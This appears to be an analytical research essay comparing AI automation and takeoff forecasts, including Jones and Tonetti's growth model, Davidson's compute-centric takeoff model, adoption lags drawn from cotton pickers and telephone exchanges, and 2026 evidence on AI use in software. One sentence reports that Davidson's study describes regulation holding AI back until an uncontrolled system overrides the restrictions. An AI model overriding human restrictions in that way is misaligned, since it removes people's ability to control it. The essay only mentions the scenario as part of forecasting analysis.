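| Automation rate at the start | 1.7% | About 4% |
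| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

Each speed has three variants. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people keep 3 percent of tasks for ever. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

If automation follows the historical pattern, the three variants are almost indistinguishable for 75 years and then diverge. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its starting rate. If people keep some tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines do everything, growth explodes. Even then, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a February talk, income becomes infinite only after about two centuries.

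If automation proceeds at the computer industry's speed, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The equations allow this because they include no limits on land or energy, so the date is best read as the time by which growth has become too fast for the model to describe. The simulation also starts in 2020, and American income per person did not grow by the average of 4 to 6 percent a year that this scenario projects for the first half of the 2020s. If the scenario is otherwise right, its dates are too early.

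The forecasts changed between versions. The projected gain in income by 2060 on the historical pattern was 19 percent in the January paper, 13 percent in March, and 15 percent in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May. For the faster scenario, which the slides call "Moore's Law Everywhere", projected growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10 percent to 13 percent. The contrast between the two scenarios did not change.

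### Why the two futures differ so much

The only important difference in the inputs is how fast machines improve. It has such a large effect because it changes how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ (phi), which they approximate as

Φ ≈ [people's yearly improvement + x / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output

For the historical pattern, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 1 (0.95 by a more exact calculation). With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent, it is about 2. Both values are for the variant in which the human share shrinks without reaching zero.

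When Φ is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one, and growth explodes. When Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If population grows 1 percent a year and Φ is 0.95, growth per person settles at 19 percent a year, but with Φ this close to 1, the economy accelerates so slowly that it takes a very long time to reach that rate.

The approximate formula equals 1, the threshold for explosive growth, at an automation rate of 1.75 percent, almost the same as the 1.7 percent estimated from ChatGPT's labels. If automation follows the historical pattern, whether growth eventually explodes depends on a difference much smaller than the likely error in the labels. Halving the automation rate and leaving the other inputs unchanged gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of only 1.3 percent, so growth would not speed up. For an economy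 like the past one, the forecast of a slow start is more reliable, because growth over the next few decades is much the same whether the rate is a little above or below the threshold.

Weak links slow growth even in the fast scenario. With Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2 percent, a simple feedback equation would reach infinity in about 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40 years.

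Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, had already shown that most of the growth arrives later when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. They count slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but judge it unlikely to succeed. They point out that it requires a large gap in computing power and data between AI that starts to speed up the economy and AI that can automate all of it. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such gap because it includes a general stock of ideas but not computing power or training data.

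### Whether the scenarios leave out fast AI

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this complaint more broadly. Coey accepts the method as a way to account for past growth but finds nothing in the model specific to AI. A growth economist could have built it ten years ago, and it uses little evidence from what AI systems have done in the last few years.

One of Coey's objections is that ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would pay most to automate whichever task was holding them up. Breeders, for example, developed a tomato that machines could harvest. But such efforts have also stalled, as with the last 1 percent of American mail. Directed research would eliminate weak links sooner, but how much sooner depends on how hard the last tasks are.

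Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the main drag on growth is that the number and skill of human workers rise slowly. Workers that a firm can copy would remove much of that drag. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so using AI to improve AI cannot make AI progress accelerate ahead of the rest of the economy. Coey was responding to the January version, before Jones and Tonetti added the computer scenario. That scenario lets machines improve much faster, but it still has no digital workers and only one stock of ideas.

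Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, and robots that do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The blog's author thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce similar growth given those assumptions. If so, the dispute is mostly about the automation rate, and the elasticity matters much less once people are no longer the scarce input. The author accepts that other inputs, such as energy, could still be scarce.

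The blog also questions whether every task on a fixed list is essential. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport as work that people may do for decades. The author replies that some such tasks could stay human without holding back growth. The telephone exchange is a precedent, since customers gave up wake-up calls and messages when the operators left. But a production function with σ below 1 does not allow an economy to drop a task, so it probably overstates how much the least important tasks can hold back growth.

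A forecaster can expect very capable AI without expecting very fast growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline.

The critics are right that neither scenario can be used to test whether AI will be faster than any earlier machine. Both take their speed from data that end between 2017 and 2023, and the faster one assumes that AI will at most match the computer industry's past automation rate. For the share of tasks done by machines to rise from 81 percent in 2023 to 99 percent in 2035, the automation rate would have to average about 25 percent a year, six times the computer industry's.

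New labels could soon show whether the rate is as high as 25 percent. The machine share was 81 percent in 2023. By 2026 it would reach 82 percent at a rate of 1.7 percent, 83 percent at a rate of 4.2 percent, and about 91 percent at a rate of 25 percent. A language model's labels are too rough to distinguish the first two rates, but they should show a jump of ten points. But the labels count work that machines have taken over, so the measured share could stay near 82 percent for some years after AI became able to do much more.

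## Putting historical delays into compute-centric takeoff models

At the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, machines need more than a century to go from doing 20 percent of the work to doing 90 percent. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to do all of it in about three years. The model starts from the computing power needed to train AI and uses no data on how employers adopted earlier machines. A forecaster can add that history, but first needs to know which delays the three-year estimate already includes.

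### How the model arrives at three years

The central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI system with the quality of the training method. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of computer arithmetic.

effective compute = spending on computing × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

If a better algorithm lets developers train the same system with half as many operations, effective compute doubles without anyone buying a chip.

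AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes more effective compute to train than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson calls the ratio between the two the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 10,000, and he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

The evidence for the gap is thin. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which makes the gap about five steps. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. A brain 10 percent larger is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so a very speculative extrapolation gives about 120 more points for a brain ten times larger. Training a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing, which is two steps. But this estimate treats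 ability as a single scale, when machines can gain different abilities at very different times. For example, pocket calculators could multiply seven-digit numbers decades before any machine could hold a conversation.

The next step is to estimate how fast developers cross the gap, using the growth rates that apply once investors recognise AI's potential. The model assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks.

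| Source of growth | Assumed pace | Tenfold steps a year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Operations per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 at first |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run | Grows 72 percent a year until it reaches a limit | 0.31 |

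The first three rows add up to a little over 0.3 steps a year. Davidson uses about 0.4, which allows for faster chip improvement later. If using a larger share of the world's chips covers one of the four steps, the other three take 3 / 0.4, or seven to eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives about 12 years.

In that simulation, people still do all the research. When AI does a share x of the research tasks, researchers can focus on the rest, which multiplies their output by 1/(1 − x). AI may also do its tasks on a far larger scale than people did, and in Davidson's simplified version the total gain can then reach 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20 percent of the tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half of them by a factor of 2 to 8. With this feedback included, the best-guess takeoff shortens from 12 years to about 5.

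The upper limits depend on how severely the remaining human tasks bottleneck research. An exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the exponent would be 1.43, and automating half the research tasks could speed up research by at most a factor of 2.7 instead of 8.

Finally, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already do more than a small share of the economy's work. This reduced the typical gap from 4 steps to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work reduced the median takeoff further, to about three years.

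| Years from 20 to 100 percent | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| If full automation needs about 100,000 times less training compute | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The median is not precise to the year. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary published with the interactive version, gives 3.6 years.

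The simulated durations also leave out unfinished cases, just as lists of abolished jobs do. They include only runs in which AI can do everything by 2100, which excludes between 10 and 20 percent of the main runs. Some of the excluded runs would have had a takeoff under way in 2100, probably a slow one, so the upper percentiles are somewhat too low.

### Comparing three years with a century

If the human share of tasks falls from 80 to 10 percent in three years, it halves every year on average. That is a continuous automation rate of ln 8 / 3, or 69 percent a year, about 40 times the 1.7 percent at which machines have taken over work in American business since 1950. The ratio for Davidson's median is slightly higher, because an automated share that rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent in three years passes 90 percent after 2.6 years.

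But the 69 percent describes what AI could do, whereas the 1.7 percent describes what machines actually did. If engineers had invented every machine of 2023 in 1950, capability would have jumped in a single year, but the measured automation rate would still have depended on how quickly firms bought the machines. Davidson's starting point is AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn worldwide. Firms would realize that gain only if they used AI wherever it was profitable.

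The one-year limit in the definition of "readily" does account for one kind of historical delay, the time needed to reorganize work around a new technology. Bell needed two to three years to prepare one telephone exchange for automatic switching, so even a flawless switch could not "readily" have automated the operators' work. A task that needs a long redesign counts towards Davidson's 100 percent only once AI is good enough to need less reorganization.

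The definition does not cover the years in which an organisation could make the changes but doesn't. Owners of working horses, railroads bound by a union contract and growers waiting for a neighbour to try the machine first all delayed in this way. The model has no term for this delay, and Davidson lists the omission among its main limitations.

### Adding an adoption lag

A simple way to include historical delays is to give every task its own adoption curve. Suppose AI becomes able to do new tasks at an even pace during a three-year capability takeoff, and the machine share of each task then follows a logistic curve, taking the same time to rise from 10% to 90%. The machine share of all these tasks together is the average of many identical curves with staggered starting dates.

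Let T be the three years and k the growth constant of each curve, which is 4.39 divided by its lag. At τ years after the midpoint of the whole process, the combined share is

s(τ) = (1/kT) × ln[(1 + e^(k(τ + T/2))) / (1 + e^(k(τ − T/2)))]

The curve is symmetrical, so the 10–90 lag is twice the time from the midpoint to 90 percent. Setting s to 0.9 and solving for τ gives

combined lag = (2/k) × ln[(e^(0.9kT) − 1) / (e^(0.5kT) − e^(0.4kT))]

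For a task lag of 16 years, as with the American cotton picker, k is 0.275 and kT is 0.824. The numerator is 1.099 and the denominator is 0.119. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 9.2, is 2.22, and multiplying that by 2/k gives 16.2 years.

The last two columns below also require assuming that early users already have AI doing 10 percent of a task by the time it can readily do that task.

| 10–90 lag of each task | Combined 10–90 lag | AI's share of the work in year 3, when it could do all of it | Year in which AI does 90 percent |
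|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 65% | 4 |
| 9 years (cotton picker, Southeast) | 9.3 years | 20% | 11 |
| 16 years (cotton picker, United States) | 16.2 years | 15% | 18 |
| 41 years (mean of Grübler's cases) | 41.1 years | 12% | 43 |

The combined lag depends almost entirely on the slower process. With a 16-year task lag, lengthening the capability takeoff from 5 years to 12 raises the combined lag only from 16.5 years to 18.5. With a 2-year task lag, the same change raises it from 4.4 years to 9.7. Forecasters who want to know when AI will do most of the work should therefore put more effort into estimating the task lag than the capability takeoff, unless they have good reason to think the task lag will be very short.

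The average lag is not enough to model the delay if lags vary widely between tasks. If half the work has a lag of 2 years and the other half has a lag of 41 years, AI does about half of all work by year 4 but does not reach 90 percent until about year 35.

These figures probably overstate the delay, because the historical lags include years when the machine was still improving. Tractors could not weed between rows until 1924, and machine picking cost more than hand picking in the Southeast for most of the 1950s. This calculation already includes such improvements in the capability takeoff, so using the full historical lag counts some of them twice. The double counting affects the picker's 9-year lag in the Southeast less than the tractor's 32-year lag, because most of the picker's lag came after machine picking had become cheaper than hand picking there.

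Davidson's own guess is in the same range. In a shorter essay, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he expects about ten years between AI actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks and doing more than 95 percent, if AI does what people intend. On a logistic curve, going from 20 to 95 percent takes almost exactly as long as going from 10 to 90 percent, so his estimate is close to the second row of the table. His reasons are that computers and the internet took decades to affect economic growth noticeably, that people whose work is at risk will try to block AI, and that society will be cautious about handing over decisions.

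The calculation also holds the lag constant while AI improves. Suppose firms need ten years to install AI that can do a fifth of their work, because they have to rebuild jobs around it, but only one year to install AI that can do everything. If the stronger system arrives in year 3, it is in use by year 4, when the weaker one would have been less than halfway installed. AI's share of the work would then rise from modest to nearly total in about a year. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, describes this possibility and an extreme form of it, in which regulation holds AI back until an uncontrolled system overrides the restrictions.

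The history of cotton pickers and telephone switches cannot settle how likely this is, because those machines could not help install themselves. However, some delays would remain even with very capable AI, such as an insurer's wait for garages to agree to new terms.

### Whether slow adoption also slows AI itself

So far we have kept the capability takeoff at three years, regardless of how slowly firms adopt AI. In Davidson's model, slower adoption also slows AI progress, because AI does some of the research that produces better AI and raises the economic output that pays for larger training runs.

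In the two best-guess runs, takeoff lasts about 5 years with AI helping and about 12 years if developers build AI systems only for demonstrations and never put them to work. Slow adoption can therefore add at most about 7 years to the best-guess takeoff. If it lengthened the simulations' median takeoff in the same proportion, the median would rise from 3 years to about 7.

This limit holds only inside the model. Even in the 12-year run, investors sharply increase spending on chips and research once AI could readily do 6 percent of tasks, whether or not anyone is paying for that work. Real investors might want to see revenue first. If customers were slow to buy, spending would rise later than in the model and the takeoff could last more than 12 years. Davidson acknowledges that the model uses rough assumptions about investment instead of representing the incentives behind it.

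He nevertheless expects the figure to be much closer to 5 than to 12, because the adoption that matters most happens inside AI companies. Chip design and AI software development aren't customer-facing, so they attract less regulation and public distrust. A lab can use AI in its research without anyone else's consent, and AI already writes most of the code at leading labs. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* cautiously assumes that by the time AI can do 20 percent of general cognitive work, it does 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and speeds up progress 1.3 times. A more aggressive assumption is 40 percent and 1.8 times.

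The historical cases support part of this argument. Independent telephone companies with no operators to dismiss could design everything around the switch, and a laboratory likewise controls its own procedures. No laboratory worker can veto automation as New York's printers could. The Postal Service is a less encouraging precedent. It also controlled its own sorting, but it still could not automate the last 1 percent because its machines could not read some addresses. In a laboratory, the tasks that AI cannot yet do would slow the rest of the work, and so could a shortage of chips for experiments.

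*Takeoff speeds report* examines how far AI could progress without more chips. Davidson thinks there is about a 65 percent chance that, if AI could do all software research, algorithms would improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of hardware. He expects this acceleration to last for two or three tenfold improvements. It would happen at the end of the capability takeoff, so it has little effect on the three-year figure. But AI could improve that much while most employers had barely begun to use it.

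### Whether AI will skip partial automation

Machines have usually taken over part of a job long before the rest. *Takeoff speeds report* gives a reason AI might not follow that pattern. Giving a talk, for example, involves learning the subject, planning, writing, checking and speaking. An AI that can write the talk only from a plan in a special format may save no time, because someone has to produce the plan in that format. Employers might therefore wait to adopt AI until it can do almost the whole job.

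Davidson illustrates this with 100 small tasks that AI learns one at a time in random order. Every job needs 90 of them, and an employer can use AI in a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. On average, AI can do 80 of them once it has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks, and all 90 once it has learned nearly all 100. If AI learned one task a month, employers would wait more than seven years before they could use it, and it would then take over every job completely within about eleven months.

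The integral-task model of the telephone exchange also predicts a long wait followed by a complete change. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* notes that restructuring usually takes decades, so a takeoff of a few years would leave no time to rearrange work around AI that can do only parts of it. Davidson concludes that partial automation would still come first, but perhaps only by a little, so he reduces his estimate of the effective FLOP gap.

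An AI system that can do a whole job also avoids much of the redesign. A machine that could listen, talk and take messages like an operator would have worked in the old telephone exchange without new dials or numbers. So how much of the delay from connected tasks carries over to AI depends on whether AI arrives as a narrow tool or something closer to a replacement worker.

Other history points towards a longer interval. The same essay estimates that machines may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's tasks with simple methods that don't help automate the others. Computers also took decades to go from beginner to champion level at chess, draughts and Go. Davidson counts this among the best arguments for a slow takeoff, since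 it would be odd for AI to cross the human range faster in nearly all valuable work than in a board game. He suggests possible reasons for the slow progress in those games, including that few people invested in them and that the programs did not help to improve themselves.

Both patterns have precedents, so a forecaster should not assume that partial automation will give a long warning. If AI skips that stage, its share of work could remain low until shortly before it can do everything. Even the impact takeoff might then look short when measured from the 20 percent mark, because the slow part would come before AI reached that mark.

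### Delay in other models

Later models borrow much of Davidson's structure and add other kinds of delay. In *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI links AI development to a model of the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The share of tasks that AI can do is

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ]

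Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, C is the capability of current AI measured in effective compute, T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and Δ is the effective FLOP gap measured in tenfold steps. The formula applies while C lies inside the gap. If f₀ is 20 percent and Δ is 4, each tenfold increase in C automates another 20 percent of all tasks.

Most of the delay in *GATE* comes from adjustment costs, which make chips and other capital more expensive per unit the faster they are built. The model also includes something close to the problem with the cotton picker, which worked but cost too much. AI can do some tasks beyond its training by computing for longer on each one. If the training run was ten times too small for a task, running the AI on that task costs 10 to 100 times as much. Such a task may be technically possible for years before it is worth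 automating.

However, the automated share depends only on computing power, and no firm delays using AI that would be profitable. A single planner makes every decision in the interest of consumers. Workers who lose their tasks either move to new ones at once or never work again. Rules that reserve jobs for people, such as judge or lawyer, are left to later versions of the model. In a review for Epoch, Greenblatt compares the model with Davidson's original and with simpler ones, including Davidson's more recent work, and thinks it better represents how income from AI pays for new chip factories. That improves the link from adoption to capability, but it does not measure how quickly customers adopt AI.

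Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus on how the remaining tasks are distributed by complexity. They assume that automation advances steadily from simpler tasks to harder ones, so it is eventually complete if human work has a maximum complexity, but otherwise some tasks always remain. They simulate full automation in 5 years and in 20, a "business-as-usual" path on which machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and a burst of automation followed by a long tail of hard tasks. They assume the timing in each scenario, so the paper provides no evidence for one duration over another.

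Korinek and Suh's model does include one reason machines might do less than they could, a shortage of capital. The economy starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and one unit of either does the same amount of an automatable task. If AI suddenly became able to do 95 percent of tasks, capital could do only 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent, of the work. About 72 percent of workers would stay in jobs that machines could do, at much lower wages, until firms had built more capital. In the simulated burst of automation, labour becomes scarce again after about nine years, once enough capital has accumulated. Davidson, by contrast, finds that a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely holds up automation.

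In one model in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that spending on AI workers takes effect gradually over several years. This delay reduces growth only slightly, and growth still exceeds 30 percent a year under plausible assumptions. But the result applies to an economy in which AI can already replace workers and firms are eager to use it, so it covers the lag in building AI workers but not the lag in giving them work.

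They also argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth only through lasting global coordination. The history of protected jobs is consistent with this. New York's printers delayed the adoption of computers at their own newspapers for up to ten years, while papers elsewhere went ahead. Local resistance can add years to a forecast for one city or profession without slowing the world economy or AI research much.

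The 2026 growth models also lack an explicit adoption lag, so a forecaster who wants one still has to add it. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate combines historical adoption delays with the time it took to invent the machines, and Farboodi and colleagues assume that firms switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper.

### Faster algorithms

Davidson's baseline assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which now looks much too slow. Davidson called this conservative because most measurements at the time showed doubling every one to two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates gains of about sixfold a year, or a doubling every four to five months.

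The pace of algorithmic progress rises from 0.12 tenfold steps a year to 0.78. Better algorithms alone would then cross a gap of four steps in about five years, instead of 33 at the old pace. In the simple calculation, one of the four steps is covered by using a larger share of the world's chips. The new figure raises the speed for the other three from 0.4 steps a year to a little over 1, so they take about three years instead of seven or eight, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

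This calculation assumes that gains on benchmarks carry over fully to all cognitive work. Davidson chose a low figure because he doubted that, and the size of the gap is still a guess. But only a very large correction would restore the original pace.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a similar account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms had improved sixfold a year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 methods. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive work at 10³² operations, about 20 times as many. With his slower rate of algorithmic progress,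 the same training run would be nearly 200,000 times too small.

Algorithmic progress also depends less on the wider economy. A new chip factory takes years to build and needs customers to justify it, whereas a better training method can spread through a laboratory in weeks. This strengthens the case for a capability takeoff near or below the short end of the 5-to-12-year range. But Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so laboratories still need revenue or patient investors.

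Faster algorithms shorten the impact takeoff much less than the capability takeoff. If each task still had a 16-year lag, cutting the capability takeoff from three years to one would reduce the combined lag only from 16.2 years to 16.0.

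## Judging whether AI is adopted faster than earlier machines

Giving each task a 16-year lag assumes that employers will take up AI about as slowly as American farmers took up the cotton picker. Many people who study the history of technology think this is roughly right, but many who build AI strongly disagree. By late 2026, evidence had come in from software, call centres, driverless taxis and medicine, but both sides often cite the same figures.

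### The argument for decades

People who expect AI to be adopted slowly often cite the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but steam took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Newcomen's engine moved up and down, which suited pumps better than mills, burned so much coal that it paid mainly at coal mines, and was far too heavy for a vehicle. Railways raised the demand for horses for a time, because people needed them to carry goods to and from stations. If AI follows this pattern, engineers will have to improve it for one use after another, and employers will have to redesign their work around it each time.

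Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan describes their four stages in a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* Developers improve what AI models can do, companies turn the models into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations restructure around them. He expects the restructuring to take decades and thinks it has hardly started, even in software.

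In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. A new medicine, for example, may need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however quickly a computer designs it. The argument therefore depends on whether better AI could remove those obstacles too.

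### The reply that AI resembles a worker

Critics of the view that AI will spread as slowly as earlier machines think it could remove many of the obstacles to adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, emphasises that AI is general and in some ways similar to a person. Lawyers can consult it much as they would consult a paralegal. Employers already know how to give people instructions, so a sufficiently capable AI system might require no more reorganisation than a new employee.

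The critics also expect AI to do much of its own installation. AT&T's staff spent two to three years preparing each telephone exchange for automatic switching, and a steam engine could not help design a factory. An AI system that can write software could connect itself to a company's records, test the result and train the staff. A company can also copy software to every office at once, without building a new factory at each site.

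Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, adds that developers can retrain an AI model for a new task, whereas most older machines did only what their makers designed them for. He estimates that it took about 70 years from the main breakthrough to widespread adoption for steam, 30 for electric motors, 12 for the internet and 5 for generative AI. These figures are weak evidence because, as Robusto acknowledges, people can dispute both the breakthrough and adoption dates. His count for steam starts with James Watt's improved engine of 1769, and starting with Newcomen's earlier engine would add 57 years. More importantly, he counts a technology as widely adopted when many people use it, which may happen long before it does most of their work.

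The two sides also disagree about whose behaviour sets the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor often cite hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and managers are careful. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters matter most, particularly AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. That is a good point about AI research, where a few companies do much of the work, but it is less convincing for near-complete automation of a whole industry. If the boldest tenth of law firms gave all their work to AI and the others gave it none, AI would do only about 10 percent of legal work. That share would reach 90 percent only if the cautious firms followed or lost most of their clients.

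### What cheap engineering would and would not speed up

Suppose AI makes engineering work ten times faster. How much sooner a firm can automate depends on what was delaying it.

When the delay comes from connected tasks, faster engineering shortens design and building but not the time needed to get other people to agree. If the insurer that wants AI to assess damaged cars needs 15 months to rebuild its systems and then 9 months to negotiate with garages, the project takes 24 months. Engineering that is ten times faster would cut this to 10.5 months, and even instant engineering would leave the 9 months of negotiation.

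Equipment causes almost no delay in office work. Workers already have computers, and a company can usually pay for AI by the month, so it doesn't have to wait for an old machine to wear out or be large enough to justify buying a new one. But someone still has to build the data centres. Jobs that involve moving things also need a car or robot in each place where the AI works, and although cheap engineering can improve the design, building a fleet still takes time.

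Delays caused by rules and distrust are harder to shorten. AI can prepare a safety case or draft a new union contract, but the regulator or the union still has to approve it. AI may help indirectly if regulators ask for a number of trouble-free uses instead of a number of years, because a widely used system can reach that number quickly.

Cheap engineering could make the largest difference in automating exceptions. In the earlier example, a firm with a million cases a year could profitably automate about 46 percent of them when each solution cost $10,000. If AI cut that cost to $100, it would be worth automating any kind of case that occurred at least 20 times a year. The firm could then automate about 5,100 kinds, which make up 93 percent of its cases.

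That calculation assumes that the firm knows which cases the machine gets right. Narayanan points out that an AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might do the same 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. The firm can hand over 70 percent of the work to the first kind of agent, but someone has to check everything the second kind does, so cheap engineering helps little. Narayanan and his colleagues tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes consistency and detecting when a task has gone wrong, rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

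### Using AI and giving it the work

Survey estimates of AI use vary widely because some surveys count users and others try to measure how much work is done with AI. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If all the users had 40-hour jobs, each would have used it for an average of between half an hour and three and a half hours a week.

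Narayanan and Kapoor interpret this as wide but shallow adoption. They note that personal computers reached only 20 percent of adults in their first three years, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot and its owner may have used it for longer. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week shopping on Amazon. The objection has some force, because a programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent may save a day's work, while a clerk who chats with an AI system for an hour may gain nothing. Neither the number of users nor the hours of use measures the machine share, and the 2024 figures are too old to show how much people relied on agents in 2026.

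Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on the question asked. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Neither figure measures how many decisions doctors have handed over to AI, which is probably very few.

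Surveys of companies show a similar gap. Robusto reports that the share of businesses regularly using generative AI in at least one part of their work rose from 33 percent in 2023 to over 70 percent in July 2024. But *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which only 2 percent had made large job cuts because of AI they had already installed. Another 21 percent had made large cuts because they expected AI to do the work later, so layoff announcements are an unreliable sign of automation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy.

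### Software

Programmers have handed over more of a well-defined task than almost anyone else. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude generated more than 80 percent of the company's new production code by June, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026).

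If Google's two figures are about six months apart, the human share halved from 50 to 25 percent in half a year. The odds, meaning the ratio of the AI share to the human share, rose from 1 to 3. That gives a growth constant of ln 3 / 0.5, or about 2.2 per year, and a 10–90 lag (the time to go from 10 to 90 percent) of two years, compared with three for the tomato harvester. This estimate rests on only two points, and the last 10 percent may take much longer, as it did with mail. But even a four-year lag would be very short by historical standards.

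AI writes a smaller share of code outside the leading laboratories. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports a survey by the programming-tool company JetBrains in which 90 percent of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47 percent of the code. A 2025 survey by another company, Sonar, put the share at 42 percent but included code that AI had only helped to write, so the two surveys cannot be used to calculate an automation rate.

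Writing code is also only part of a software engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies in which it takes 9 to 61 percent of working time, and Narayanan suggests about a third in his talk. If it is a third, and having AI write 75 percent of the code saves 75 percent of that time, AI has taken over about 25 percent of the job. Across the full range of studies, the figure is 7 to 46 percent. The real saving may be smaller because checking the AI's code takes time, but AI also helps with testing and planning.

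Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They argue that AI shortens the building stage and leaves people in charge of the rest. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30 percent.

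The gap between those numbers looks like a failure, but it is about what one would expect if writing code was a quarter of the work. When a fraction p of the work becomes eight times faster and the rest does not change, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/8)

For this to equal 1.3, p must be about 0.26. Output would then rise by only 36 percent even if writing code took no time. The estimate is rough because much of the eightfold increase in code may be unnecessary, and releases vary in size. Still, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding and delivering now limit the pace. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, reports that Fiona Fung, who manages Anthropic's coding products, also no longer considers coding the bottleneck.

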